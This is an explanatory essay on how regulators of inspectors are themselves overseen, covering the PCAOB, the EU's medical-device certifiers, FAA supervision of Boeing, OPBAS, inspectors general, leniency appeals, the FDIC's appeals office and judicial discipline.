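Courts threw out the convictions of Middendorf and Wada in 2023, after the government gave up its case against them. The prosecutors had argued that the lists were the PCAOB's property and that the defendants had obtained them by fraud. But in December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled, in an unrelated case about leaks from a health agency, that a regulator's confidential plans are not property for this purpose. The fraud laws therefore did not cover the leak, though nobody had shown that it didn't happen. A legislature that sets up a meta-auditor would be wise to make leaking its inspection plans a specific offence. The meta-auditor can also protect itself by choosing some audits only after the firms have closed their files, when a leaked list would be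 much less useful.

### The board in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB and transferred its work to the SEC, but the Senate took the provision out. The SEC still had authority over the board, and its new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair to step down that summer. New leadership took over in February 2026 under Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm EY. The SEC also approved a PCAOB budget 9.4 percent lower than the year before, with cuts to board members' pay.

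The reformers have a reasonable complaint about money. The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* points out that the board's budget grew by 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, and that it can charge more than 8,400 companies without asking Congress. The SEC was supposed to restrain the board but approved each increase. Funding an overseer through a levy protects it from the industry, but also from people who think it wastes money. Cato also objects to one person serving as both chair and chief executive.

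Accounting firms complain that inspectors spend too much time on paperwork. RSM told the board that inspections should focus on whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The complaint may be self-interested, but it could also be right. An inspector can quickly check whether a form is missing, but needs time and expertise to decide whether an auditor should have believed a bank's estimate of its bad loans. Investors who wrote to the board also wanted it to concentrate on the biggest risks, though they meant risks such as auditors in China and private-equity firms buying into accounting.

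Bloomberg Law reports that the board plans to build its routine inspections around firms' quality controls, and that many firms like the idea. A good argument for this is that a weak control can damage hundreds of audits, while a deficient audit affects one client. But the law keeps criticisms of quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems in time. Unless Congress changes that, shifting inspections from individual audits to controls could reduce what the public learns, even as inspectors find more problems.

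In August 2026 the board published better inspection results for the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the firms have improved or the SEC has tamed the board, and says any answer is speculative because so much of the process is secret. Good results could also come from inspecting a different mix of risky and ordinary audits. The board could help settle the question by publishing separate results for the audits it chose at random, because only those can show whether a firm's work in general has improved.

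Other evidence is mixed. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which looks bad for a body that exists to protect investors. But *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the board created five specialist enforcement units in November to investigate misconduct. Those units' record of winning penalties will be better evidence than either reorganisation.

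The sharpest dispute is about the independence rules, which limit the business an auditor may do with a company it audits. In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said there were no plans to loosen them. In May 2026 he said the PCAOB should drop its independence rules and rely on the SEC's, which the SEC might then revise. He argued that some of the PCAOB's rules conflict with newer SEC ones and cause needless trouble. The PCAOB took most of its rules from the accounting profession's code in 2003, and some investors have called them too friendly to the industry, so dropping them would not necessarily help the firms. But in 2005 the board added a rule that stops auditors from selling tax services to audit clients for a fee that depends on the result, and it is unclear whether that ban would survive.

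The Dig's *Auditor independence* regards all this as a takeover by the largest firms. Hohl, Logothetis and the chair of the body that writes American accounting standards are all retired EY partners, and The Dig argues that looser rules would let the firms sell more services to the companies they audit. The shared background is a good reason for suspicion, but it is not yet proof of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires showing what the firms did to bring about the appointments or the rule changes. The old board's chairman led it into a public fight with the profession even though he had been an Andersen partner for ten years.

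### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain tried to strengthen its audit regulator after Carillion, a large construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018. KPMG had approved the company's accounts for years. The government asked John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which inspects auditors and can fine them. In December 2018 he recommended replacing it with the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. He wanted the new regulator to have clear legal powers and to be funded by a compulsory levy, because the FRC depended partly on voluntary contributions from the people it regulated.

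Successive governments supported the plan but did not enact it. The government included a draft bill in its July 2024 legislative programme but put the bill aside in January 2026, leaving the FRC in place. The United States had passed its law less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

The FRC became tougher anyway. In 2023 it fined KPMG £21 million over the Carillion audits, its largest fine up to then. A weak regulator can therefore improve without a new statute, though much then depends on who runs it. A statute does not remove that dependence. The PCAOB has the legal powers and the compulsory levy that Kingman wanted for Britain, but the SEC still replaced the PCAOB's leaders and cut its budget within a year.

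## How do governments inspect their inspectors?

Besides financial auditors, governments rely on companies to certify medical devices, on an aircraft maker's own employees to check its aircraft, and on professional associations to check whether their members guard against money laundering. In US government departments, inspectors general look for waste and misconduct. All four kinds of inspector have their own reviewers, who have found serious faults in each. The changes that followed depended largely on whether the reviewers could stop a bad inspector from working or could only complain.

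### When a public body does the work itself

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine inspection systems, nearly all American, to see when governments do all the inspecting themselves and so have no outside inspectors to supervise. The systems cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, among other things. For each one, they asked who designs the checks, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

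Public bodies did more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, people understood the risks poorly, the evidence was sensitive, and a company's claims were expensive to check. At nuclear plants, for example, public inspectors help collect evidence on cybersecurity and then judge it. With radio devices, private auditors do both, and the public body only judges the auditors. One agency could hardly test every kind of radio device, and the harm from a bad one is usually small. There are also too many company accounts to inspect directly, so the PCAOB inspects auditors instead of companies.

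Stein and colleagues describe how these systems are set up but did not measure how well they work. They also studied only nine cases, and some of their measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. A harder problem is that some products can be dangerous enough to call for public inspection but far too numerous for a public body to check. There are about two million kinds of medical device, and a bad implant can injure thousands of people. Aviation is among their clearest examples of heavy government involvement, but the US regulator handed most of the certification work on one airliner to its manufacturer.

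One proposal to governments on AI is that public bodies should take a direct part in tests that need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings, and that private auditors should check a developer's management and security under public supervision.

### Europe's medical-device certifiers

Before selling a medium- or high-risk medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The notified body's home country authorises and supervises it, but its certificates are valid across the EU, so one lax national authority can put patients in every member state at risk.

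For years, certifiers failed to notice that a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), was filling many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Up to 400,000 women received PIP implants before French regulators stopped sales in 2010. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), the fraud lasted so long because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and certifiers always announced their visits. They had the power to visit unannounced but did not use it.

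In early 2013, joint teams began to inspect the certifiers. Each team combined the national authority with experts from other countries and the Commission. The visits were voluntary at first, but later that year the Commission made them compulsory before a country could authorise a certifier or renew its authorisation. By May 2014 the teams had inspected certifiers in 22 of the 23 countries that had any.

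The teams found between 5 and 20 faults every time, and major ones in about half of the countries. Certifiers often could not show that their staff were qualified, or had not looked hard enough at manufacturers' clinical evidence. Three years after the PIP fraud came to light, only 5 of 22 certifiers had ever made an unannounced visit. The teams also found weaknesses in some national authorities, and at least one government quickly strengthened its own authority. An authority inspecting alone would have been less likely to report its own weaknesses.

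Maxwell (2013) reported that at least five certifiers had been sanctioned after the first twelve joint audits. Some had to stop certifying certain products or reassess every certificate they had issued, and one lost its authorisation completely. Others left the business before a joint audit team arrived. *New Medical Technology Regulatory Systems* (2018), from the manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe, reports that the number of certifiers fell by about 30 percent between 2012 and 2016. It says that quality improved but that the remaining certifiers had to take on "orphaned" products.

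The joint teams may not deserve all the credit. Journalists at the BMJ and elsewhere had run a seeded test, in which someone secretly plants a fault to see whether the inspector catches it. They used a fake hip implant to show how a substandard product could win approval. According to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, the scrutiny that politicians promised afterwards reduced the number of certifiers from 75 to 58.

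A stricter law, adopted in 2017, then made every certifier apply again. By February 2020, 11 had authorisation, and by January 2023, 37 did. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) counts 51 in October 2025, of which 45 had worked under the old rules. There were about 80 in 2013, according to McGuireWoods' *EU Regulation Medical Devices Changes Continue* (2013), so at most a little over half of them remained after both rounds. The others did not all fail an inspection, because some chose to leave and Brexit removed the British certifiers. MedTech Europe expected that the loss of the British certifiers would leave others to take over 30 to 40 percent of certificates.

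The loss of capacity contributed to long delays. Authorising a certifier under the new law took an average of 1,041 days, nearly three years. Manufacturers had filed about 13,000 applications by summer 2023 and more than 26,000 a year later. *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices* reports that three-quarters of product certifications still took more than a year in 2024. Manufacturers were partly to blame, because many of their applications were badly incomplete. Some manufacturers stopped selling devices for rare conditions. To prevent shortages, the EU postponed its deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028, so devices approved under the discredited system could stay on sale longer.

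Most of this shortage was temporary. The Commission now considers capacity for ordinary devices comparable to its earlier level, and RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that certifiers cut staff in 2025 for lack of work. The EU could probably have avoided some of the trouble by authorising enough certifiers before manufacturers needed them.

It is less clear how much safer patients are. The Commission knows of no major device scandal since the new law, but it has little data from before the law to compare with. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. Outside experts take part when a country authorises a certifier, but routine supervision afterwards is still left to the national authority and varies a good deal. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission asked for outside experts to take part in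 this supervision too.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every American airliner and certifies each finished plane as fit to fly. It has delegated much of this work to a unit inside Boeing, whose members are Boeing employees acting for the FAA. The FAA supervises the unit and can revoke its authority. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation reviews the FAA, but can only make recommendations.

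Delegation saves the FAA from employing thousands more engineers, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification work on the 737 MAX, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the plane for 20 months.

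In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that process had let the FAA approve the 737 MAX with an incomplete understanding of MCAS. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* lists poor communication and weak guidance on adding new technology to old designs among the causes. The FAA also had no sound way to focus its supervision of Boeing's unit on the biggest risks. This looks like Agrell and Gautier's soft capture, in which the regulator relies on the firm's own information.

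The Boeing employees had a conflict of interest too. In 2020, a House committee cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. That December, Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose for the unit and made it an offence for Boeing's managers to interfere with them.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but its target dates for 13 of them ran from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. That October, the inspector general called the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The FAA was not using data to decide what to audit, and its audits were not designed to give a full picture of the company. The DOT Office of Inspector General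 (2024) also found that, three years after accepting the earlier recommendations, the FAA still had trouble dealing with allegations of undue pressure, and it made 16 more recommendations.

The FAA did use its stronger power over the final check of each plane. It stopped Boeing from certifying finished 737 MAXs in 2019 and finished 787s in 2022, and had its own inspectors certify them instead. In September 2025 it let Boeing certify planes again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. In July 2026 it let Boeing's unit certify all planes of both types. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the FAA had compared eight months of its own inspectors' results with those of Boeing's inspectors and found them similar.

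Such a comparison is much better evidence than a promise from Boeing, but it has limits. If the two groups inspected different planes, nobody checked the same plane twice, so it was not a back-check. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them. Serious faults are also rare. If each group checks 200 planes and one plane in a hundred has a serious fault, inspectors who catch every fault should find two and inspectors who miss half should find one, which is too small a difference to tell from chance. The FAA would learn more by continuing to re-inspect some of Boeing's planes at random, without warning.

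The comparison also doesn't measure how well Boeing's employees judge new designs, which is where the MCAS failure began. In 2025, the FAA renewed the unit's wider authority for three years. The standard term is five years, according to Reuters.

### Britain's money-laundering supervisors

Criminals need accountants and lawyers to set up companies, buy property and move money. In Britain, 22 professional bodies check that accountants and lawyers take precautions, such as finding out who their clients really are. Together they supervise more than 41,400 firms and practitioners. Many of these bodies also represent the people they supervise and depend on their fees, so they may have a reason to be lenient with them.

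In 2018 the UK government created the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) to oversee the professional bodies that check whether lawyers and accountants follow anti-money-laundering rules. OPBAS is part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, and the professional bodies pay for it. It reads their case files, rates their work, and can order improvements or publicly censure a body, but it cannot fine one.

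OPBAS's reports kept finding similar problems. The fourth found that the bodies it assessed complied well with the formal rules but had not improved enough at supervising, according to the FCA's *OPBAS publishes report on legal and accountancy sector supervision*. The fifth found that none of the bodies assessed was fully effective in every area, and that fines had fallen in number and value. In March 2026 OPBAS (2026) reported moderate improvement, but enforcement was still weak.

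In its latest ratings, OPBAS assessed six bodies in eight areas. Three were fully effective at keeping records, but none was fully effective at supervision or enforcement, and in each of those two areas three were only "partially effective".

OPBAS blames a habit it calls "assisted compliance", in which a body keeps helping a member fix problems when it should be taking action. In extreme cases, the body supplied a template for the document that the member had failed to write. Some bodies let members choose which client files to show the inspector. One body found that a member had no proof of having checked its clients. The body asked to see about 1 percent of the member's client risk assessments, then relied on the member's word that it had fixed the problem.

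OPBAS accepts that assistance is sometimes appropriate, and a small bookkeeping firm with a missing form may need help more than a fine. But the penalties vary more than the offences seem to. In 2023–24 the accountancy bodies issued 201 fines averaging about £1,900, while the legal bodies issued 39 averaging about £12,100. The accountancy bodies also expelled 48 members for money-laundering failures, and the legal bodies expelled one. OPBAS saw no clear evidence that the two professions differed much in how well they followed the rules. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, points out that much of the legal total comes from one active supervisor, the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

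OPBAS issued its first public censure in 2025, against the Institute of Certified Bookkeepers. By then the UK government had consulted on giving OPBAS more powers, on merging the 22 bodies into a few, and on two versions of a single public supervisor. In October 2025 it decided that the FCA should supervise the accountants and lawyers directly, once Parliament passes the necessary law.

OPBAS spent seven years describing a problem it could not solve, which could be called a failure of meta-review, but its reports gave the government a record of what was wrong that critics of the professional bodies would otherwise have had to piece together from outside. Nobody knows whether a stronger OPBAS would have worked, because the government never tried one. OPBAS also has a conflict of interest, because it is part of the FCA, which will take over the work of the bodies OPBAS criticised. The FCA will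 have no members to please, but it will have tens of thousands more firms to supervise, and no equivalent of OPBAS will rate its files unless the government creates one.

### Inspectors general and their council

In 1978 Congress began placing inspectors general in federal departments to audit them and investigate misconduct. Each works inside a department but also reports to Congress. The president appoints and can dismiss those in the largest departments. More than 70 inspectors general belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which Congress set up in 2008.

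Inspectors general review one another's work. Every three years, auditors from one inspector general's office examine another office's audits and give it a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. Accounting firms used to review one another in a similar way, and inspectors general may be similarly reluctant to embarrass a colleague. But unlike the firms, they do not compete for clients, and the departments they audit do not choose them.

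Complaints about an inspector general's own conduct go to the council's Integrity Committee, most of whose members are inspectors general themselves. The committee can investigate but not punish, and it sends its findings on presidential appointees to the president. In 2021 it found that Laura Wertheimer, the inspector general for the federal housing finance regulator, had abused her authority, and she resigned. In 2024 it found that Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for Homeland Security, had misled senators about his past and spent $1.4 million of public money on a law firm's investigation of former colleagues, but President Biden left him in office.

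On January 24, 2025, the Trump White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal, but the White House gave neither. One of those dismissed was Eric Soskin, whose office had criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing three months earlier, though the dismissals covered too many departments to be about any one report. They do show how little the council's judgments counted, since the president kept Cuffari, whom the Integrity Committee had found guilty of misconduct, and removed many inspectors general against whom the committee had found nothing.

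Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could notify Congress and dismiss them again 30 days later. The requirement to notify Congress can therefore delay a dismissal and force a president to explain it, but it cannot stop a president who is determined to remove an inspector general.

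The White House budget office then withheld the council's funding from October 1, 2025. The websites the council ran for itself and many inspectors general went offline, including pages where people could report fraud. Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected, and the budget office later released some of the funds. The accountants' trade association had also withheld funding from the Public Oversight Board. Although no industry threatened the inspectors general, they were just as dependent on funding that others could withhold.

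### The president's power to dismiss

Congress might have protected inspectors general better by letting presidents dismiss them only for specified reasons, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to do that in 2021. The Supreme Court has since made such a law much harder to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, it considered Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump had not relied on any of these. According to the National Constitution Center, the Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overturned a 1935 precedent. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it.

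The ruling leaves some exceptions. Chief Justice John Roberts named the courts and the Federal Reserve as institutions that do not necessarily exercise executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling also did not concern inspectors general. The law covering them has never limited a president's reasons for dismissing them, only how he must announce it. But it is now hard to see how Congress could give stronger protection against dismissal to a federal overseer that investigates people or imposes penalties.

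The argument for letting a president dismiss inspectors general is serious. Voters can remove a president but not an inspector general, and someone has to be able to dismiss an official like Cuffari. If only other inspectors general could do it, they might protect one another. But a president has most reason to dismiss the inspectors who find fault with his own administration, and he could use this power to remove them even when they do their jobs well.

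Congress can avoid this by keeping its own overseer, such as its audit office, the GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss. But in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The GAO can therefore criticise an agency in public but cannot penalise it. Charles Bowsher, who headed the GAO at the time and lost the case, later chaired the Public Oversight Board.

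## Who corrects a penalty that is too light or too heavy?

OPBAS could criticise the professional bodies for weak enforcement, but it could not increase the fines they imposed. Courts can change individual penalties, though usually only when the punished party appeals. If a fine is too low, the firm has no reason to appeal, the enforcer is unlikely to challenge its own decision, and the people the firm harmed normally have no right to appeal.

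Suppose an enforcer imposes 100 penalties a year, of which 60 are about right, 20 are too heavy and 20 are too light. Appeals correct three-quarters of the heavy ones, so 5 heavy errors and 20 light ones remain. If every wrong penalty is off by £10,000, the errors cancel out before the appeals, but afterwards the average penalty is £1,500 too low.

The enforcer has also lost 15 appeals, which is embarrassing. The next year it lowers its penalties, so that 8 are too heavy and 40 too light. Appeals correct 6 of the heavy ones. The enforcer seems to have improved because it lost 6 appeals instead of 15, but the number of uncorrected errors has risen from 25 to 42.

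This assumes that the enforcer dislikes losing. One that cares more about the final amount might instead set its penalties high, expecting the court to cut them. Appeals also cost money, so the heavy penalties that stand may fall mostly on people who couldn't afford a lawyer.

There are good reasons to favour the punished party. Most people think it is worse to punish someone too much than too little, and a defendant needs to know at some point that the case is over. These reasons are much stronger for a person facing prison than for a large company facing a fine. Even for prison sentences, they justify making a penalty harder to raise than to lower, but not exempting light penalties from review. Britain reviews penalties that may be too lenient in at least two areas, the discipline of health professionals and criminal sentencing.

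### Health professionals who keep their jobs

Ten regulators oversee British health professionals and, in England, social workers. When a nurse or doctor faces a serious complaint, a panel decides whether to restrict, suspend or strike off that person. The regulators send their panels' final decisions to the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), a public body that can ask a court to overturn a decision that does too little to protect the public. In the year to March 2025, the PSA received 2,230 decisions, reviewed 1,216 of them, examined 70 in detail and went to court over 21, according to its *Appealing fitness to practise decisions*.

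The Professional Standards Authority also finished 28 court cases that year, some of them begun earlier, and won or settled 26. In 17 of those 26, the professional received a new sanction, and nine of the 17 professionals were struck off. The remaining nine cases went back to a panel. The Authority was busier the next year, when it reviewed 1,404 decisions, lodged 35 appeals, and won or settled 21 of the 24 appeals that ended.

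In one case, two women who did not know each other separately accused the doctor who had treated them. Both said the doctor had spoken in a "hypnotic" way and asked them to undress. The panel considered each account on its own and found the charges not proved. The court held that the panel had misunderstood when one account can support another, and it ordered a new hearing. If only the accused could appeal, nobody would have challenged the panel's decision.

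The PSA's high success rate shows that it chooses its cases carefully, but it doesn't show how many lenient decisions go unchallenged. The PSA can't go to court merely because it disagrees with a panel, and it may decide not to appeal when lawyers put its chances below 50 percent. In 2024/25 it judged six decisions insufficient but did not appeal them, though in some such cases the doctors' regulator may already have been appealing. The courts also sometimes refuse to impose a heavier penalty. Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority update* (2026) describes a surgeon who was suspended for eight months by a tribunal. A High Court judge increased the suspension to twelve months, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that only striking him off would be enough.

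The PSA's review is also one-sided, but in the other direction. In 2024/25 it closed 621 cases without a review because the panel had already struck the person off, suspended them indefinitely or refused to let them return. It leaves those professionals to appeal for themselves. This is sensible, but it affects how the PSA judges progress. The PSA reviewed fewer decisions than the year before because more of them were low-risk or had ended in striking off, and it took this as a sign that panels were improving. They may well have been, but a panel that struck off people who deserved a suspension would have produced the same figures. To tell the difference, the PSA would need to look at how often professionals win their own appeals.

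The PSA can also influence panels by writing to the regulators about weaknesses that don't justify a court case. It sent 253 such comments in 2025/26, up from 155. The regulators seem to want some of this scrutiny. In 2024/25 they asked the PSA to consider appealing 28 of their own panels' decisions, and it appealed eight.

### Criminal sentences that are too short

Since 1988, England and Wales have had a way to challenge sentences that seem too light. The Sentencing Academy's *Attorney General's References* (2025) explains that anyone can ask the attorney general to look at a Crown Court sentence for certain serious crimes. The attorney general or their deputy, the solicitor general, must personally decide whether to refer the sentence to the Court of Appeal. The court raises a sentence only if it is "unduly lenient", meaning it falls outside the range a judge could reasonably have thought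 appropriate. The court does not raise a sentence just because the appeal judges would have been tougher.

Most requests go no further than the attorney general. According to the *Report and Business Plan 2024* from the Attorney General's Office, people asked for 1,200 sentences to be reviewed in 2023. The scheme covered 841 of them, the law officers referred 139, and the court increased 93. The court found 81 percent of the referred sentences unduly lenient but increased only 67 percent. It can leave an unduly lenient sentence unchanged, for instance because an offender serving a community sentence has made exceptional progress. Referrals rose slightly in 2024, to 146.

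The court appears to have increased fewer sentences recently. Reeves (2025), in *Sentencing*, told Parliament that the court had considered 102 cases so far that year and increased the sentence in 59 percent of them. In the six months to March 2026, only 30 offenders received longer sentences, according to Hansard's *Unduly Lenient Sentence Scheme* (2026). Judges may have become tougher, the law officers may have referred weaker cases, or the change may be due to chance.

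Appeals by offenders still change sentences much more often than the leniency scheme does. The Judicial Office's *A Review of the Year in the Court of Appeal, Criminal Division* (2026) counts 2,580 sentence applications and 387 successful sentence appeals in the year to September 2025, about four successful appeals for every sentence the court increased in 2023. Some of these appeals made little difference. One young man who had joined a riot won only because the judge had sent him to prison instead of a young offender institution, and his term stayed at 14 months. The ratio doesn't show that judges are usually too severe, because offenders can appeal against many sentences that the leniency scheme doesn't cover.

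The deadlines favoured offenders as well. Anyone who thought a sentence too light had 28 days to ask for a review, with no exceptions, while an offender could get permission to appeal late. The Victims' Commissioner's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes the case of Tracey Hanson, whose son was murdered in 2015. She heard about the scheme on the 28th day and applied at once, but the attorney general's office rejected her application because it arrived after court hours. In another case, a drug trafficker's appeal was late because his lawyer's email had been stuck in an outbox. The court still considered the appeal, 167 days after he was sentenced, and rejected it on its merits.

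In April 2026 the government announced that victims and bereaved families would have up to six months to challenge an unduly lenient sentence where the interests of justice require it (Victims' Commissioner, *Victims given more time to challenge unduly lenient sentences*, 2026). This is fairer to victims, though some offenders will wait longer to find out whether their sentence is final.

Under the scheme, two politicians, both ministers, choose which sentences go to the court. They might prefer cases that have been in the newspapers, and their office's business plan includes finding opportunities for media coverage of high-profile cases. The danger is limited because the ministers can only ask for a longer sentence, and the judges decide whether to impose one.

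### The SEC's own judges

Defendants have more to fear when the body that accuses them also decides the case. For years the SEC could take a fraud case either to a federal court, where the defendant could have a jury, or to an administrative law judge on its own staff. A defendant who lost in-house had to appeal to the SEC's commissioners, who had authorised the case, before an outside court could review it. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act let the SEC seek fines in-house from almost anyone, where previously it could do so mainly from firms and people in the securities business.

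In 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had won against 90 percent of defendants before its own judges since October 2010, compared with 69 percent in federal court. A former SEC judge, Lillian McEwen, told the newspaper that her chief judge had criticised her for ruling too often in favour of defendants. The SEC's inspector general investigated and found no evidence to support claims of bias.

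The two success rates are hard to compare because the SEC chose where to bring each case. Suppose that SEC judges and juries are equally fair, and that the SEC wins 95 percent of strong cases and 55 percent of weak ones in both settings. If 35 of its 40 in-house cases are strong, it would win 36 of them, or 90 percent. If only 14 of its 40 court cases are strong, it would win about 28, or 69 percent. The whole gap would then come from the choice of cases. But the SEC might instead have sent its weak cases to its own judges because it expected them to be sympathetic, and then the gap would understate their bias. In a more detailed study of the outcomes in 2017, the law professor Urska Velikonja found no robust link between where a case was heard and its result.

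The SEC had trouble keeping the staff who bring cases separate from the commissioners who judge them. In 2022 it disclosed that enforcement staff had been able to open memos written to help the commissioners decide cases, and the next year it dismissed 42 pending cases. It said the access had not affected its decisions.

The Supreme Court settled the matter in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), ruling six to three that anyone facing a fine for securities fraud has a right to a jury. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. Its own judge and commissioners had found against him and ordered him and his firm to pay a $300,000 fine. Justice Neil Gorsuch mentioned the disputed success rates in a separate opinion, but the ruling did not depend on them, because a constitutional right to a jury applies even where the agency's judges are fair.

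In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that more than 200 laws let agencies impose fines themselves. A jury protects people from an agency that is too harsh, but trials are slow and expensive. An agency with a limited budget may drop small cases or accept low settlements, and nobody can appeal a case the agency never brought. The ruling could therefore lead to fewer offences being punished too heavily and more being punished too lightly or not at all. A count of the cases the SEC has dropped because of the ruling would be useful.

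### Banks that dispute their ratings

A bank supervisor's most important decisions are often ratings and instructions, which never reach a jury. A poor rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and make expansion harder. Since 1994, US law has required the federal supervisors to offer banks an independent appeal. But White & Case's *FDIC amends its supervisory appeals review process* notes that a review counts as independent under the law if the reviewer does not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the decision. A colleague from another department would meet that standard.

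The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has repeatedly changed who hears these appeals. For years, a committee drawn largely from its own board heard final appeals. The FDIC moved appeals to a separate office in 2021, brought the committee back in 2022 under different leadership, and voted for a separate office again in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026) connects the latest change to sharp criticism of the FDIC's supervision and of its examiners' behaviour. The office opened on August 4, 2026, with three reviewing officials, according to Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026).

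The FDIC first proposed panels of three outsiders, at least one with experience supervising banks. National Mortgage News' *FDIC adds banker to regulatory appeals board in final rule* reports that commenters asked for a former banker as well, and the FDIC agreed. The FDIC also let banks appeal more of the findings that lead to enforcement cases. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FDIC creates new office to handle appeals of material supervisory determinations* (2026) says banks welcomed the change. Another national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, plans something similar.

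Banks had reason to want a better appeals process. The law professor Julie Andersen Hill found in 2015 that they seldom appealed and rarely won when they did. A bank may decide not to appeal because the examiner it would accuse of a mistake will be back next year. The FDIC invites banks that suspect retaliation to contact its ombudsman, but retaliation would be hard to prove if it were only a slightly worse rating.

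The new office can still correct only ratings that are too harsh. A bank with an undeservedly good rating will not appeal, and its customers can't, because ratings are confidential. Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures under lenient state supervisors, and an appeals office would never have seen those lenient ratings. If examiners dislike losing appeals, they may also become more lenient with doubtful banks, like the enforcer that cut its penalties.

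The former banker on each panel will understand the business, but may also share the banks' outlook. The banks asked for this seat, and deliberate action by the industry is part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But there is little wrong with asking for something in a public consultation, and nobody has shown that the seat has made decisions worse for the public. To find out, the FDIC could track whether banks whose ratings the office raises get into trouble more often than others with the same rating. It could also have the office review a random sample of good ratings.

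### Judges who discipline judges

Appeal courts correct judges' rulings but don't discipline judges for misconduct. In the US federal courts, a complaint of misconduct goes to the chief judge of the region, who can dismiss it or appoint a committee of judges to investigate. A council of judges can then reprimand the judge or stop assigning them new cases for a time, but only Congress can remove a judge from office.

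In 2004, after members of Congress complained that judges were protecting one another, Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked a committee led by Justice Stephen Breyer to examine the judicial conduct and disability system. The other members were two former chief judges of appeals courts, two former chief judges of trial courts and the chief justice's administrative assistant, according to Brookings' *An examination of the judicial conduct and disability system*. The committee recognised the danger in having judges investigate judges and called it "guild favoritism".

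According to the Judicial Conduct Reporter's *Federal Judicial Discipline* (2006), the committee selected 593 of about 2,000 complaints filed over three years, choosing those that seemed most likely to have merit, such as complaints from lawyers. It also reviewed 100 chosen at random and, separately, 17 that had attracted publicity. It estimated that chief judges and councils had mishandled only about 2 to 3 percent of complaints in general. But SCOTUSblog reports that they had mishandled five of the 17 high-profile complaints, an error rate of almost 30 percent that the committee called far too high.

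The low error rate can hide a failure to act on justified complaints. Most people who complain about a judge are unhappy with a ruling, which the misconduct law does not cover, so dismissing their complaints is easy and correct. If 97 of 100 complaints have no merit, a chief judge who dismisses all 100 without reading them has an error rate of only 3 percent, despite wrongly dismissing all three justified complaints. The committee reduced this problem by concentrating on complaints more likely to have merit, but the share of justified complaints that chief judges wrongly dismissed would have been a better measure.

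The high figure comes from only 17 cases, so the true rate for such complaints could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 55 percent. Publicised cases may also be harder to decide, or chief judges may find it hardest to act when a colleague's reputation is at stake. Either way, a committee made up almost entirely of judges published a damaging finding about judges. It had a definite list of cases to read, and Congress was waiting for the answer.

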